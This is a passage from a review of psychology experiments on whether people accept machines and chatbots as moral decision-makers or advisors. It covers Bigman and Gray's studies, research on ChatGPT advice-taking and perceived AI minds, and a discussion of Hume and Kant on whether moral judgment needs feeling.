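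The main measure was permissibility. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether it was appropriate for the human or machine to make such decisions, whether it should be the one to make them, and whether it should be forbidden from making them. These questions measure opinions about who should decide, not whether the decision itself was right.

In Study 1, participants rated a human driver 4.33 and a computer program 2.80 for making life-and-death decisions on the road. In Study 2, they rated a human committee 3.42 and CompNet 1.80 for making parole decisions.

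People might object to a machine making decisions only because they expect its decisions to be worse, so the next four studies specified the decision and its outcome. In Study 3, a car has hit a boy called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5 per cent chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either Dr Jones or a machine called HealthComp decides to operate, and Jason dies. Participants rated the doctor 2.81 and the machine 1.91. In Study 6, Jason recovers fully, and the ratings rose to 3.43 for the doctor and 2.71 for the machine.

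Studies 4 and 5 concerned a drone strike on a suspected terrorist, ordered by either Colonel Jones or CompNet. In Study 4, the missile missed its target and killed four children, and participants rated the colonel 2.97 and the machine 1.69. In Study 5, some participants instead read that the strike killed the terrorist and caused only minor injuries to bystanders. Success raised the ratings for both but did not significantly narrow the gap between them. Participants preferred that a human decide, even when the machine made the same decision with the same good result.

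Almost all of these scenarios involve death or serious injury, so they cover only a narrow part of moral life. Bigman and Gray also acknowledge that they did not test whether people object just as much to machines making non-moral decisions. The description of parole in Study 2 may have widened the gap by mentioning the prisoner's remorse and the "emotional testimony of the victims", which makes responding to emotion look like part of the job. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025) reports that people view AI more favourably for settling refugees or running welfare-to-work schemes than for granting parole.

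### How much of the gap comes from perceived feeling?

Bigman and Gray also asked participants how well the decider could think (agency) and feel (experience). They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect into the parts that run through intermediate steps and a remainder, to estimate how much of the machine's lower permissibility rating went with its lower perceived agency, how much with its lower perceived experience, and how much with neither.

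In Study 4, the researchers coded the machine as 1 and the human as −1, so the total effect is half the difference between their ratings. The machine's rating was 1.69 and the human's was 2.97, a difference of −1.28, so the total effect is −0.64.

The part of the effect that runs through perceived experience is −0.43, the product of two numbers. The first is based on how much less feeling participants saw in the machine. They gave Colonel Jones 3.28 for experience and CompNet 1.16, and half of that difference is about −1.05. The second is how much permissibility rises with each extra point of perceived experience, about 0.41 among people who judged the same decider and saw the same amount of agency in it.

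The same calculation for agency gives −0.10 (−0.49 times about 0.20). The remaining −0.11 is the direct effect, which was not statistically significant. Perceived lack of feeling accounts for −0.43 of the −0.64 gap in Study 4, or about two-thirds.

The proportions changed a great deal from study to study:

| Study | Decision and result | Total | Through agency | Through experience | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
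| 2 (labels as published) | Parole, no result given | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.09 | −0.32 |
| 3 | Surgery, child dies | −0.45 | −0.23 | −0.37 | 0.16 (not significant) |
| 4 | Drone strike, children die | −0.64 | −0.10 | −0.43 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| 4, repeated | Same, with no mention of compassion | −0.56 | −0.21 | −0.27 | −0.08 (not significant) |
| 5 | Drone strike, good or bad result | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.38 | −0.19 |
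| 6 | Surgery, child recovers | −0.36 | −0.33 | −0.18 (not significant) | 0.15 (not significant) |

Participants in the original Study 4 were told that CompNet was "totally lacking in emotional compassion" and that Colonel Jones had plenty of it. When the study was repeated without those descriptions, participants still gave the machine only 1.08 for experience, and perceived experience still accounted for nearly half of the gap.

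The agency and experience labels for Study 2 are probably swapped. In all the other studies in the table, the estimate through experience has the larger standard error, a measure of uncertainty, at 0.07 to 0.17 compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for agency. This is expected because people see a much bigger difference between humans and machines in feeling than in thinking, and multiplying by a bigger number also multiplies the uncertainty. In Study 2, however, the published standard errors are 0.13 for agency and 0.04 for experience. Swapping the labels would make the study match the others and make experience the larger part, at −0.39. The accepted manuscript by Bigman and Gray has the same labels as the journal version, so any mistake was made before typesetting.

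In Study 6, only agency was a statistically significant mediator. The estimate for experience was too imprecise to show that people stop caring about feelings once a decision turns out well. Its confidence interval ran from −0.47 to 0.12, which includes both no effect and an effect as large as the one in Study 4. Study 6 also differed from Study 3 in two ways, because Jason survived and the text no longer mentioned emotions.

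A larger problem affects every row of the table: Bigman and Gray randomly assigned participants to read about a human or a machine, but could not randomly assign them to see more or less mind in it. Someone who hates the idea of a computer ordering missile strikes may rate it low on everything, including its ability to think and feel. Permissibility and perceived mind would then be correlated even if neither affected the other.

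The machine ratings are also little help in estimating the effect of perceived feeling, because almost everyone put the machines at the bottom of the scale. In Study 5, ratings of how much Colonel Jones, a human officer, could feel varied about four times as widely as the same ratings of CompNet. The estimated benefit of a one-point higher rating therefore comes mostly from people who judged the colonel. Applying that estimate to machines assumes that people would react the same way to a machine they thought could feel.

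The evidence that feeling makes a difference is better for humans. In a further experiment with 485 people, Bigman and Gray described Colonel Jones as high or low in agency and in experience, the capacity to feel. Permissibility was 3.24 when he was high in experience and 2.76 when he was low. High agency raised it by a similar amount, from 2.71 to 3.27. But most people can feel, so an officer who feels little may strike participants as damaged or dangerous. Gray says in the interview that people find a human without emotions as unnerving as a machine with them.

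### Giving the machine an emotional voice

Study 8 tested the explanation on a machine. All 240 participants read that HealthComp would decide on Jason's operation, then heard a recording of HealthComp speaking. Half heard a flat computer voice say that it had no emotions, and the other half heard an expressive voice say that it could experience them. If people reject machine judges because machines cannot feel, participants should have found the emotional version more acceptable.

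The recording raised the amount of feeling people saw in the machine from an average of 1.14 to 1.95. But permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, and the difference was not statistically significant. This is the only one of the nine studies in which the researchers directly changed a machine's perceived capacity to feel, and it did not show that this made the machine more acceptable as a moral decision-maker.

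However, the result does not disprove the explanation. Even with the emotional voice, HealthComp scored below 2 out of 5 for experience, while the human doctor in the other surgery studies scored about 4. Estimates from those two studies suggest that an increase of 0.81 in perceived experience should raise permissibility by only 0.1 to 0.2 points. Permissibility actually rose by 0.14, with a margin of error of about 0.28 in either direction, so the experiment was too small to distinguish no effect from the modest one expected from the earlier studies.

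Bigman and Gray offer a different explanation. Their mediation analysis suggested that the emotional voice made the machine more acceptable by raising both perceived agency (0.16) and perceived experience (0.12), but also made it less acceptable in some other way (−0.21). They suspect that people found the emotional machine creepy. The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed in 1970 that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until the robots are almost human and suddenly become repellent. He called this drop in liking the uncanny valley. Gray argues in the interview that a machine that seems to feel is disturbing, whatever its face looks like, because people have a basic expectation that machines do not feel.

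The negative figure might also be a by-product of the method. The three parts have to add up to the total, which was only 0.07, half the difference between the two groups. If people who like HealthComp rate it generously on everything, the analysis will overstate how much perceived mind improves permissibility, and the remainder will have to be negative even if nobody felt uneasy. Participants may also not have believed a machine that announced its own emotions, or may have thought its makers were trying to manipulate them.

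Other research gives some support to the idea of unease. In an experiment with 624 people, *Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* compared decisions by four robots and a human, all shown in photographs. Participants credited the creepiest robot with almost as much mind as the human but rated it the least moral of the five before it had decided anything. They also judged utilitarian decisions more harshly when creepy robots made them. More perceived mind evidently doesn't guarantee more moral authority. But the robots differed in appearance as well as in perceived mind, and the effect on judgments of decisions disappeared in a second study that replaced the photographs with symbolic faces, so a text-only chatbot may not provoke this reaction.

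*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) separated feeling from independence more cleanly. In four experiments, 2,702 participants read about an AI described as sentient, autonomous, both or neither. Sentience did more than autonomy to make people see a mind in the AI and care about how it was treated, but autonomy did more to make the AI seem threatening. This makes it less likely that people are most alarmed by the idea of a machine that feels. The same descriptions would suit a larger version of Study 8, in which participants said whether the AI should make moral decisions.

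An AI's manner also affects trust for reasons unrelated to feeling. *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study by Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao, who found that trust depends on how well an AI's style suits the seriousness of the situation and the choice the AI makes, so a friendly style does not earn trust by itself. An expressive voice may have seemed out of place in a computer deciding whether to risk a child's life.

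### Evidence since 2018

Direct replications of the nine studies by other teams are hard to find, and most later researchers have examined related questions. According to Joo's summary, Young and Monroe found in 2019 that people who saw more capacity for feeling in an AI also trusted its decisions in moral dilemmas more. That agrees with the mediation results from Studies 3 to 5 but seems to conflict with Study 8. People may respond differently to a belief they already hold than to one that others try to persuade them of. Those who already think that AIs can feel may be comfortable with machines in general, whereas Bigman and Gray played an emotional voice to people who mostly didn't think AIs could feel.

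People are also readier to blame an AI if they think it can feel. Joo asked 180 people about cases based on real incidents, such as an AI that put high-status people first when allocating Covid vaccines. Participants divided responsibility between the AI, its programmer, the company and the government, and gave the AI 7.8 per cent on average. Those who rated the AI one point higher on experience, on a seven-point scale, assigned it about 4 more percentage points of responsibility, while those who rated it one point higher on agency assigned it about 1 more. In follow-up experiments, participants blamed the AI more when Joo gave it a name, an age and hobbies. People who think an AI can feel may therefore treat it as a fuller moral agent, trusting its judgment more and blaming it more for its mistakes.

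Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* that people reacted less strongly to unethical decisions by an AI than to the same decisions by humans. The difference was accounted for by people perceiving less agency and experience in the AI.

*Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust* reports experiments in which people played games for money with a bot. Researchers altered the bot's picture or description to change how much thinking or feeling people saw in it. How far people trusted the bot depended on perceived agency rather than perceived experience. Perceived experience affected how generous they were to it, which fits the original link between feeling and protection. However, the trust in these games was trust that a partner would return some money, which is very different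 from trust in its opinion on a moral question such as euthanasia.

### What people accept from an unfeeling machine

Most people accept an unfeeling machine having some part in a moral decision, so they don't seem to treat the ability to feel as a strict requirement. In Study 7, Bigman and Gray asked 100 people to choose who should decide about Jason's operation. Of these, 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and only 4 chose HealthComp. People seem to object mainly to machines having the final say. Chatbots, too, usually give advice, but Study 7 cannot show whether a doctor would change a decision because of that advice, or whether beliefs about the machine's feelings would make a difference.

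Study 9 tested whether competence could make up for missing feelings. In one version, participants had to choose between the doctor and the machine. When both had a success rate of 75 per cent, 7 per cent chose the machine. When the machine's success rate was 95 per cent and the doctor's was still 75, 72 per cent chose the machine. The machine's level of compassion was the same in both conditions, so most people were willing to give up compassion for a better chance of success.

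People preferred the more accurate machine only when they saw it side by side with the doctor. In another version, participants read that doctors succeed 75 per cent of the time on average, and then each judged either the machine or the doctor, with a success rate of either 75 or 95 per cent. The higher success rate made no significant difference. The machine that succeeded 95 per cent of the time scored 2.63, slightly below the average doctor's 2.94. People rarely see a chatbot's accuracy next to a friend's or a doctor's, so this version is probably closer to ordinary life.

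Some people may refuse an AI doctor however large the benefit. In the interview, Gray recalls asking how many extra hospital beds an AI doctor would have to pay for before people preferred it to a human. The typical answer was around 50, but some participants still refused at 1,000. Gray was speaking from memory about results that are not in the main paper, so the numbers are approximate.

The type of task matters too. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, distinguish making moral decisions from enforcing rules that somebody else has made. In one of their five studies, 299 people read about a bank that employed either an AI or a human executive to make sure it behaved ethically. The AI scored 5.24 out of 7 and the human 4.21 on a measure that combined willingness to use the bank with questions, adapted from Bigman and Gray, about whether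 the arrangement was appropriate. Having nothing at stake was an advantage for the AI here, as participants suspected it less of ulterior motives than the human (3.02 versus 4.36).

The scenarios favoured the AI to some extent, because they reminded participants that executives earned more when profits rose. A later study compared the two roles directly by asking 302 participants to rate, from 0 to 100, whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical results in a clothing company's supply chain, with 100 as the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 34 for deciding what counted as fair treatment of workers and 47 for applying existing standards. So people leaned towards the human for deciding what was fair and were about evenly divided over who should apply the standards.

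Participants also explained their answers. When the job was to make moral decisions, 52 per cent wrote that morality needs a human because it is emotional, subjective or complex, compared with 33 per cent when the job was to enforce rules. The proportion who mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives rose from 18 per cent for moral decisions to 35 per cent for enforcing rules. These answers are useful because nobody suggested the reasons to participants. But the coding combined emotion, subjectivity and complexity, so the 52 per cent includes people who thought the AI would struggle with complicated cases and may not have cared whether it could feel.

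### Hume, Kant and the unfeeling advisor

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral judgment needs feeling. Bigman and Gray cite David Hume, who argued in 1751 that it needs both reason and sentiment. He thought reason can show what an action will lead to but cannot by itself make anyone prefer one result to another. For example, if a tenant wants to tell her landlord falsely that she has lost her job, a chatbot could work out that he will believe her, postpone a repair to his own roof and feel foolish when he learns the truth. On Hume's view, none of this is a reason against the lie for someone who doesn't care at all what happens to the landlord.

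A defender of AI judgment can reply that preferring one result to another does not require feeling. A chess program ranks positions without enjoying victory, and a chatbot can rank honest messages above false ones. Hume's followers would answer that the program does not care about the result and that its makers chose what counts as good. The dispute therefore depends largely on whether a judge must care about what it ranks or only has to rank it well.

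Even if moral judgment requires someone to feel, the machine itself may not need to. A colour-blind cook can pick out ripe tomatoes with a light meter if someone who sees colour has set it up. Similarly, language models learn from writing by people who have felt guilt, pity and outrage, and the models' output may reflect those reactions. This argument is weaker for new cases. A meter set up for tomatoes may be useless for aubergines, and a model that has learned from human reactions may go wrong on situations people have not yet reacted to.

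Immanuel Kant based morality on reason and held that a person should act only on principles that everyone could adopt. The tenant's principle would be to invent a misfortune whenever rent is inconvenient. If everyone did this, landlords would stop believing such stories and the lie would no longer work. This argument does not depend on sympathy for the landlord, and Kant thought that someone with no sympathy left could still help others out of duty. On this view, an AI's lack of feeling would not disqualify it as a moral judge. It might still fail for lack of agency, if it only repeated familiar arguments and could not recognise a principle as binding on itself.

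Most people seem closer to Hume than to Kant, since both agency and experience made Colonel Jones more acceptable as a decision-maker. The popularity of this view doesn't make it correct. Nor is it proved by the psychological evidence that emotions shape human moral judgment, because that evidence shows only how humans reach their judgments, and there may be another way to reach good ones.

Another reply avoids the dispute about what a moral judge needs. Advice can be sound whatever its source feels, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about the dangers of smoking. The chatbot might tell the tenant that her landlord is more likely to agree to a delay if she gives the true reason and a payment date, and she can check that reasoning against what she knows of him. People may already treat AI advice this way. *The Moral Turing Test* (2024) suggests that people can reject the idea that AI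 is a moral agent and still find its moral judgments persuasive. In the experiments in *A moral Turing test* (2026), participants' agreement ratings showed no overall preference for human or AI justifications.

This reply works best when the advisor gives reasons that the listener can examine. It is weaker when the listener has to take a verdict on trust, because then the reliability of the source matters. Signs of compassion in a person are some evidence that they will take everyone's interests seriously. People could instead judge a machine by its record of good decisions, such as HealthComp's 95 per cent success rate. That rate can be measured because surgeons and patients agree on what a successful operation is. No comparable score exists for whether to report a friend's affair or move a reluctant parent into a care home, since people would first have to agree on which answers were right.

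Sound advice does not give an AI every kind of moral authority. A person can accept that a criticism is correct and still deny that the critic has the standing to make it. The ability to feel may matter more for that standing, and for forgiveness, than it does for advice. A victim's relative who forgives a drunk driver gives up resentment she feels, while a chatbot that wrote the same words would have no resentment to give up.

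## Which beliefs about an AI's mind go with taking its advice?

Bigman and Gray asked people who should make a decision. They did not test whether people would change their own decisions when a machine disagreed. Psychologists call this advice-taking and measure it by comparing people's choices before and after they hear the advice. What people do can differ from what they say about an advisor, as when a patient says she doesn't trust her doctor but still takes the tablets he prescribes.

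Colombatto and colleagues found that people who saw more intelligence in ChatGPT followed its advice more often, while those who saw more feeling in it followed its advice less often. This seems to count against the idea that people will listen to an AI only if they think it has feelings. But the advice concerned the populations of countries, and people may want different qualities in someone who advises them on right and wrong.

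### Colombia or Germany?

Colombatto and colleagues ran their experiment in July and August 2024 and analysed the answers of 410 American adults. Each participant answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has the larger population. After each answer, participants saw a choice labelled as ChatGPT's and could keep or change their own.

The advice attributed to ChatGPT actually came from ten people who had answered the same kind of question earlier, and each participant saw one person's answers. This let the researchers control the format and accuracy of the advice, but it also made the advice mediocre. It was right 62.5 per cent of the time, compared with 62.7 per cent for participants working alone.

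The advice contradicted the participant on about 39 per cent of the 40 questions, and participants switched on 58 per cent of those. Switching barely improved their accuracy, which ended at 63.1 per cent. Participants who happened to get more accurate advice did not follow it more often, so how often they switched probably depended more on what they already thought of ChatGPT and of their own knowledge of geography than on how good the advice was.

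Half the participants rated ChatGPT's mind before this task and half afterwards. They scored it from 1 to 100 on 20 mental states, ten for intelligence (such as memory, planning and reasoning) and ten for experience (such as fear, guilt and hope). The averages were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also answered a separate question about whether ChatGPT has conscious experiences. The average answer was 21.5, but 43 per cent gave the lowest possible score.

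### Intelligence and feeling pull in opposite directions

Colombatto and colleagues then estimated how well the two sets of ratings together predicted advice-taking. Their coefficients give this equation:

A = c + 0.31I − 1.04E + 0.01IE

A is the percentage of disagreements in which a participant switched to the advice. I and E are the participant's average ratings for intelligence and experience, and c is a constant. The last term lets the link between each rating and advice-taking depend on the other rating.

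The −1.04 coefficient overstates the link with experience. The size of the coefficients suggests that the researchers entered the raw ratings. If so, −1.04 applies only to someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence at zero, which the scale did not allow. At the average intelligence rating of 59, each extra point of experience goes with about 0.45 percentage points less switching (−1.04 + 0.59). At the average experience rating of 12, each extra point of intelligence goes with about 0.43 percentage points more switching.

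If two otherwise typical participants differ by 20 points on either the intelligence or the experience rating, they should differ by about 9 percentage points in how often they switch. These figures are rough because the published 0.01 is rounded and was not statistically significant. But when Colombatto and colleagues analysed the choices one by one, they also found links of nearly equal size in opposite directions, 0.44 for intelligence and −0.45 for experience.

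The evidence is firmer for intelligence than for experience. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the intelligence coefficient is 0.15 to 0.46, while the interval for experience is −2.04 to −0.04, which only just excludes zero.

Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat knowledge and memory as signs that a system is accurate, and that they may see an emotional AI as volatile or biased. People who credit ChatGPT with hope and resentment may also differ from others in ways unrelated to those beliefs, including which AI products they use.

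### Do people want feeling only in moral matters?

Bigman and Gray's mediation analysis linked the belief that machines lack feeling with objections to machines making moral decisions. Colombatto and colleagues, however, found that people who saw more feeling in an AI followed its advice less. Both results could be right, because sympathy does not help answer a factual question, such as one about population. But a woman deciding whether to move her father into a care home might want an advisor who understands what it is like to leave a house after 50 years. Colombatto and colleagues say that the capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence when the advice concerns relationships or mental health.

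The two groups of researchers also measured different things. Accepting a machine as the decision-maker gives it power, whereas changing an answer about Colombia gives ChatGPT none, since the participant can ignore its next piece of advice. The clearest test would repeat Colombatto and colleagues' procedure with moral dilemmas instead of countries. If people want an adviser to have feelings only in moral matters, the link between experience and advice-taking should then become positive.

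Another limitation is that Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs without changing them. Someone unsure of her geography may both switch answers often and think of ChatGPT as knowledgeable compared with herself. Taking the advice might also raise the ratings. The researchers found similar average ratings whether participants did the task first or last, which makes a general shift unlikely. But people who accepted the advice could still have raised their ratings while people who rejected it lowered theirs.

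Bigman and Gray tried to change beliefs directly by giving a machine an emotional voice, but acceptance hardly changed. The more recent *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) extends the video study whose control group rated language models on mind, heart and body. The researchers randomly assigned 470 Americans to watch one of three videos or none. One video presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit, and the third presented them as companions with intentions of their own.

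People who watched the companion video attributed more mind to language models than the other groups did. On a seven-point scale, they rated the models' cognitive capacities 5.00 on average, compared with 4.47 in the other groups, and emotional capacities 2.15, compared with 1.62. Yet they did not trust the models' answers more. Their average trust rating was 4.31, compared with 4.77 among people who watched the tool video.

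This fits what Colombatto and colleagues found. The companion video raised perceived thinking and perceived feeling by roughly half a point each. If people trust an AI more when they believe it is intelligent and less when they believe it has feelings, the two changes could largely cancel out. The tool video may also have raised trust by showing what the models do well.

In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen and colleagues measured how much participants relied on an AI's answers to hard factual questions. They designed half of the answers to contradict themselves. For example, the AI might say that scuba diving is possible at the sunken city of Port Royal and then explain that diving there is completely banned. Watching the machine video made people less likely to go along with these contradictory answers. In the original study, though, that video had not changed beliefs about what language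 models can think or feel. A message can therefore make people more careful with an AI's answers without weakening their belief that it can think or feel.

### Saying and doing

At the end of their experiment, Colombatto and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted ChatGPT's advice on the countries task and in general. These are the correlations with their other measures:

| | Stated trust on this task | Stated trust in general | Advice-taking |
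|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that ChatGPT is conscious | 0.11 | 0.25 | −0.10 |
| Advice-taking | 0.58 | 0.41 | |

People who said they trusted ChatGPT on the task switched much more often. People who thought ChatGPT might be conscious said they trusted it more in general, but they did not take more of its advice. A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured no correlation between belief in its consciousness and advice-taking over a positive correlation by about 50 to 1. The analysis was inconclusive between no correlation and a slightly negative one. The table also implies that, among people with the same general trust, those who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT switched somewhat less often (a partial correlation of about −0.23).

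One reason for the gap may be that belief in ChatGPT's consciousness combines beliefs about thinking and feeling. Participants who rated it higher on either tended to see it as more conscious, but the two ratings were related to advice-taking in opposite directions. The wording of the questions may also contribute, because trust "in general" covers recipes, essays and consolation. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is conscious may trust it for company but not for answers about geography.

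Expressing trust is also easier than acting on it. Colombatto and colleagues cite earlier work in which making an artificial partner more humanlike affected people's stated trust in it more than their behavior toward it. Participants risk nothing by reporting trust on a questionnaire, but if they switch to the AI's answer, they may give up a correct one.

People can also rely on an AI that they say they don't trust. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) draws on interviews with students, who also thought aloud while comparing answers from AI and human experts. The students said they had little trust in AI because it invents facts, reasons superficially and is bad at mathematics, but they relied on it heavily. The paper's explanation is that trust depends on how much a source seems to know, while reliance also depends on how easy the source is to approach. A student may think her professor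 is far more reliable than a chatbot and still not want to take him a basic question. Interviews cannot show how common this is, but these suggest that people who report low trust in AI on a survey may still use it.

### What makes an AI seem moral?

Studies of moral advice have mostly asked participants for ratings. In *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, Liew, Tan and colleagues surveyed 758 people in Malaysia, two-thirds of them aged 18 to 20. They asked participants to imagine consulting a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude about personal moral problems, including abortion, consent in relationships and conflicts between religion and personal choice. Participants then rated such chatbots on several qualities, including perceived morality, which mainly means the ability to tell right from wrong.

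Perceived agency, likeability and intelligence each directly predicted perceived morality. When other ratings were equal, people who rated agency one standard deviation higher rated morality 0.28 standard deviations higher on average (a standard deviation measures how widely ratings spread). The figures for likeability and intelligence were 0.21 and 0.20. Liew and colleagues defined agency more narrowly than most surveys of mind perception do, as acting on one's own intentions, independently of programmers and owners.

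Seeming humanlike or alive had no direct link with perceived morality. People who found chatbots more lifelike saw more agency in them (coefficient 0.333), and people who saw more agency in them also saw them as more moral (0.277). Multiplying the two coefficients gives a small indirect link of 0.092 between seeming lifelike and seeming moral. All the measured qualities together accounted for 31 per cent of the variation in perceived morality.

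Liew and colleagues left experience out of the model because earlier surveys had found that people see very little of it in language models. But Colombatto and colleagues found that, although experience averaged only 12 out of 100, ratings varied enough between people to predict whether they took advice. Liew and colleagues' measure of likeability may have partly captured experience, since a person who thinks a chatbot cares about her will probably also find it kind and friendly.

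The survey also cannot show that any of these perceptions makes a chatbot seem moral. Everyone gave all their ratings in one sitting, and a person who likes chatbots may rate them highly on everything. Of these perceptions, likeability would matter most if it had this effect, because flattery could then make a chatbot seem wiser about right and wrong. Liew and colleagues mention an earlier study of ethical decisions in healthcare, in which people were more willing to follow an AI they found likeable, but they did not ask their own participants whether they would follow a chatbot's advice.

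#### Clever, so probably good

Experiments support the link with intelligence. *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with nearly 4,000 people, mainly in Britain. In one, participants read about either a man, Tom, who went from very low to superhuman intelligence after taking a pill, or an AI, OmegaAI, that did so through a breakthrough in machine learning. On a seven-point scale, the change raised Tom's expected morality by 0.22 points and OmegaAI's by 1.11.

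This could simply mean that people expect a more intelligent machine to know more about morality, just as it would about chemistry. Myers and Everett therefore separated moral competence from moral motivation. Competence covered knowing moral norms, predicting good and bad outcomes, and explaining why an action was right or wrong. Motivation covered wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever those goals are.

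Participants still expected the cleverer agent to have better motives:

| Change after the increase in intelligence (points out of 7) | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | 2.41 | 2.51 |
| Moral motivation | 0.84 | 1.75 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.19 (not significant) | 2.04 |

Many AI safety researchers would call the change in motivation unjustified because they accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. Myers and Everett note that more capable chatbots currently tend to match human moral judgments better, but they credit this largely to deliberate safety training. The public may thus be roughly right about today's chatbots, but for a reason that would not apply to a clever AI without such training.

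The change in motivation also complicates the debate about feeling. Participants expected a more intelligent AI to want to help people, although the description did not mention emotions. They assumed either that greater intelligence brings some feeling or that something can care about others without feeling anything, and Myers and Everett did not ask which. In either case, an AI could gain some moral authority just by seeming intelligent.

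Participants in another of the studies still rated humans above AIs on both moral competence and moral motivation. The contrast between very low and superhuman intelligence is also far greater than the difference between two chatbots that someone might use. In the final study, participants expected the jump in intelligence to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, though results on danger in the earlier studies went in both directions.

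#### Independence, feeling and threat

Pauketat and colleagues wrote descriptions of an imaginary office assistant called Corion, varying its independence and its capacity to feel. In one version, a breeze cools the room and Corion switches itself on, then decides to read about wind instead of doing its calculations. In another, Corion feels intense pleasure at the breeze and stays content long afterwards.

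People inferred each capacity from the other. Describing Corion only as independent raised its perceived capacity to feel by about 30 points out of 100, and describing it only as able to feel raised its perceived independence by about 37 points. Studies that measure just one of these beliefs may therefore pick up some of the other's influence. This is a particular problem for the survey by Liew and colleagues, which measured independence but not feeling.

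Independence may also have mixed effects on an advisor's standing. In Malaysia, people who saw chatbots as more independent also saw them as more moral. But in Pauketat and colleagues' study, Corion's independence made AI seem more threatening. A user may want an advisor that thinks for itself and still worry about what it might do. The study measured perceived mind, moral concern, threat and support for bans on advanced AI, so it does not show how this worry affects willingness to take advice.

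### Belief, outcome and domain

The answer could also depend on what people want the AI to do. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, showed 121 people in the United States and Britain three AI advisors' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. They used a questionnaire about each participant's values to choose three of four prewritten replies to each dilemma and to decide which advisor gave each one. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often picked the advisor that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite of what those values favoured, doing so 40 per cent of the time.

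Park and colleagues then asked which of the advisors participants would use for new tasks. Participants chose no advisor in 12 per cent of choices about a consultation, and in 38 per cent when the AI would act on their behalf. A belief that makes someone willing to consult an AI might therefore not make them willing to let it act. Park and colleagues varied the advisors' reasons and recommendations, not beliefs about their minds, so the experiment cannot show which beliefs matter for which kind of task.

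The table below compares these studies with Bigman and Gray's. The two that measured whether people went along with an AI's answers used factual questions. The studies with moral content measured opinions, impressions or preferences between advisors. None of them tested whether people who see more feeling, or more intelligence, in an AI are more likely to change a moral choice after hearing its advice.

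| Study | Belief about the AI's mind | Outcome | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Intelligence, experience and consciousness, as rated | Switching answers; stated trust | Facts about countries |
| Chen and colleagues | Mental capacities, changed by video | Agreeing with answers; stated trust | General facts |
| Bigman and Gray | Agency and experience, mostly as rated | Whether a machine should decide | Medicine, war, parole and driving |
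| Liew and colleagues | Agency and intelligence, as rated | Perceived morality | Personal moral dilemmas |
| Myers and Everett | Intelligence, changed by description | Expected morality, trustworthiness and danger | No particular task |
| Pauketat and colleagues | Autonomy and sentience, changed by description | Perceived mind, moral concern, threat and policy views | Imaginary office assistant |
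| Park and colleagues | None | Choice of advisor for asking, drafting or acting | Everyday moral dilemmas |
| Untested here | Intelligence or experience, as rated | Changing a moral choice after advice | Moral dilemmas |
| Untested here | Intelligence or experience, changed by the researchers | Changing a moral choice after advice | Moral dilemmas |

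## Why does AI moral advice sway people who say they distrust it?

Most people say they would rather get moral advice from a human expert than from an AI, and they trust an AI less even when it gives the same advice. But when researchers show people moral advice from a chatbot, many rate it highly and change their answers to match it. Trusting an advisor, rating its advice highly and following that advice are evidently different things, and researchers usually measure only one or two of them at a time.

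### Ratings from people who did not know the source

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 286 American adults to compare ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from robbing a passer-by at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. In each pair, a student on an introductory philosophy course had written one passage and the language model GPT-4 had written the other. Participants did not know this, and when the researchers later asked them who had written the passages, only seven suggested a machine.

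On average, participants agreed with GPT-4's passage in about two more of the ten pairs than with the student's. They judged GPT-4 the more intelligent writer in about three more pairs than the student, and the more trustworthy in one or two more. They chose each as the more compassionate writer about equally often, whereas GPT-4 should have done worse if people can detect a lack of feeling in a machine's words.

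Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a chatbot had written one passage in each pair, and asked participants to pick it out. They were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Although participants had just preferred GPT-4's passages, their average willingness to consider asking an AI for moral advice was 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Students are not a very demanding comparison, even though Aharoni and colleagues picked the best answers from a group of 68. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal, Tandon and Gray, 2025) compared GPT-4o, a newer model, with the philosopher who writes The Ethicist, an advice column in the New York Times. According to the summary in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), raters again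 did not know the source and again preferred the AI's advice, finding it more trustworthy and more correct.

People cannot always spot AI advice. In a 2023 comparison by Howe and others, readers could not tell ChatGPT's ethical advice from that of professional columnists. Meincke and colleagues, who cite this comparison, suggest that Aharoni's participants did better because nobody had told GPT-4 to imitate a human expert.

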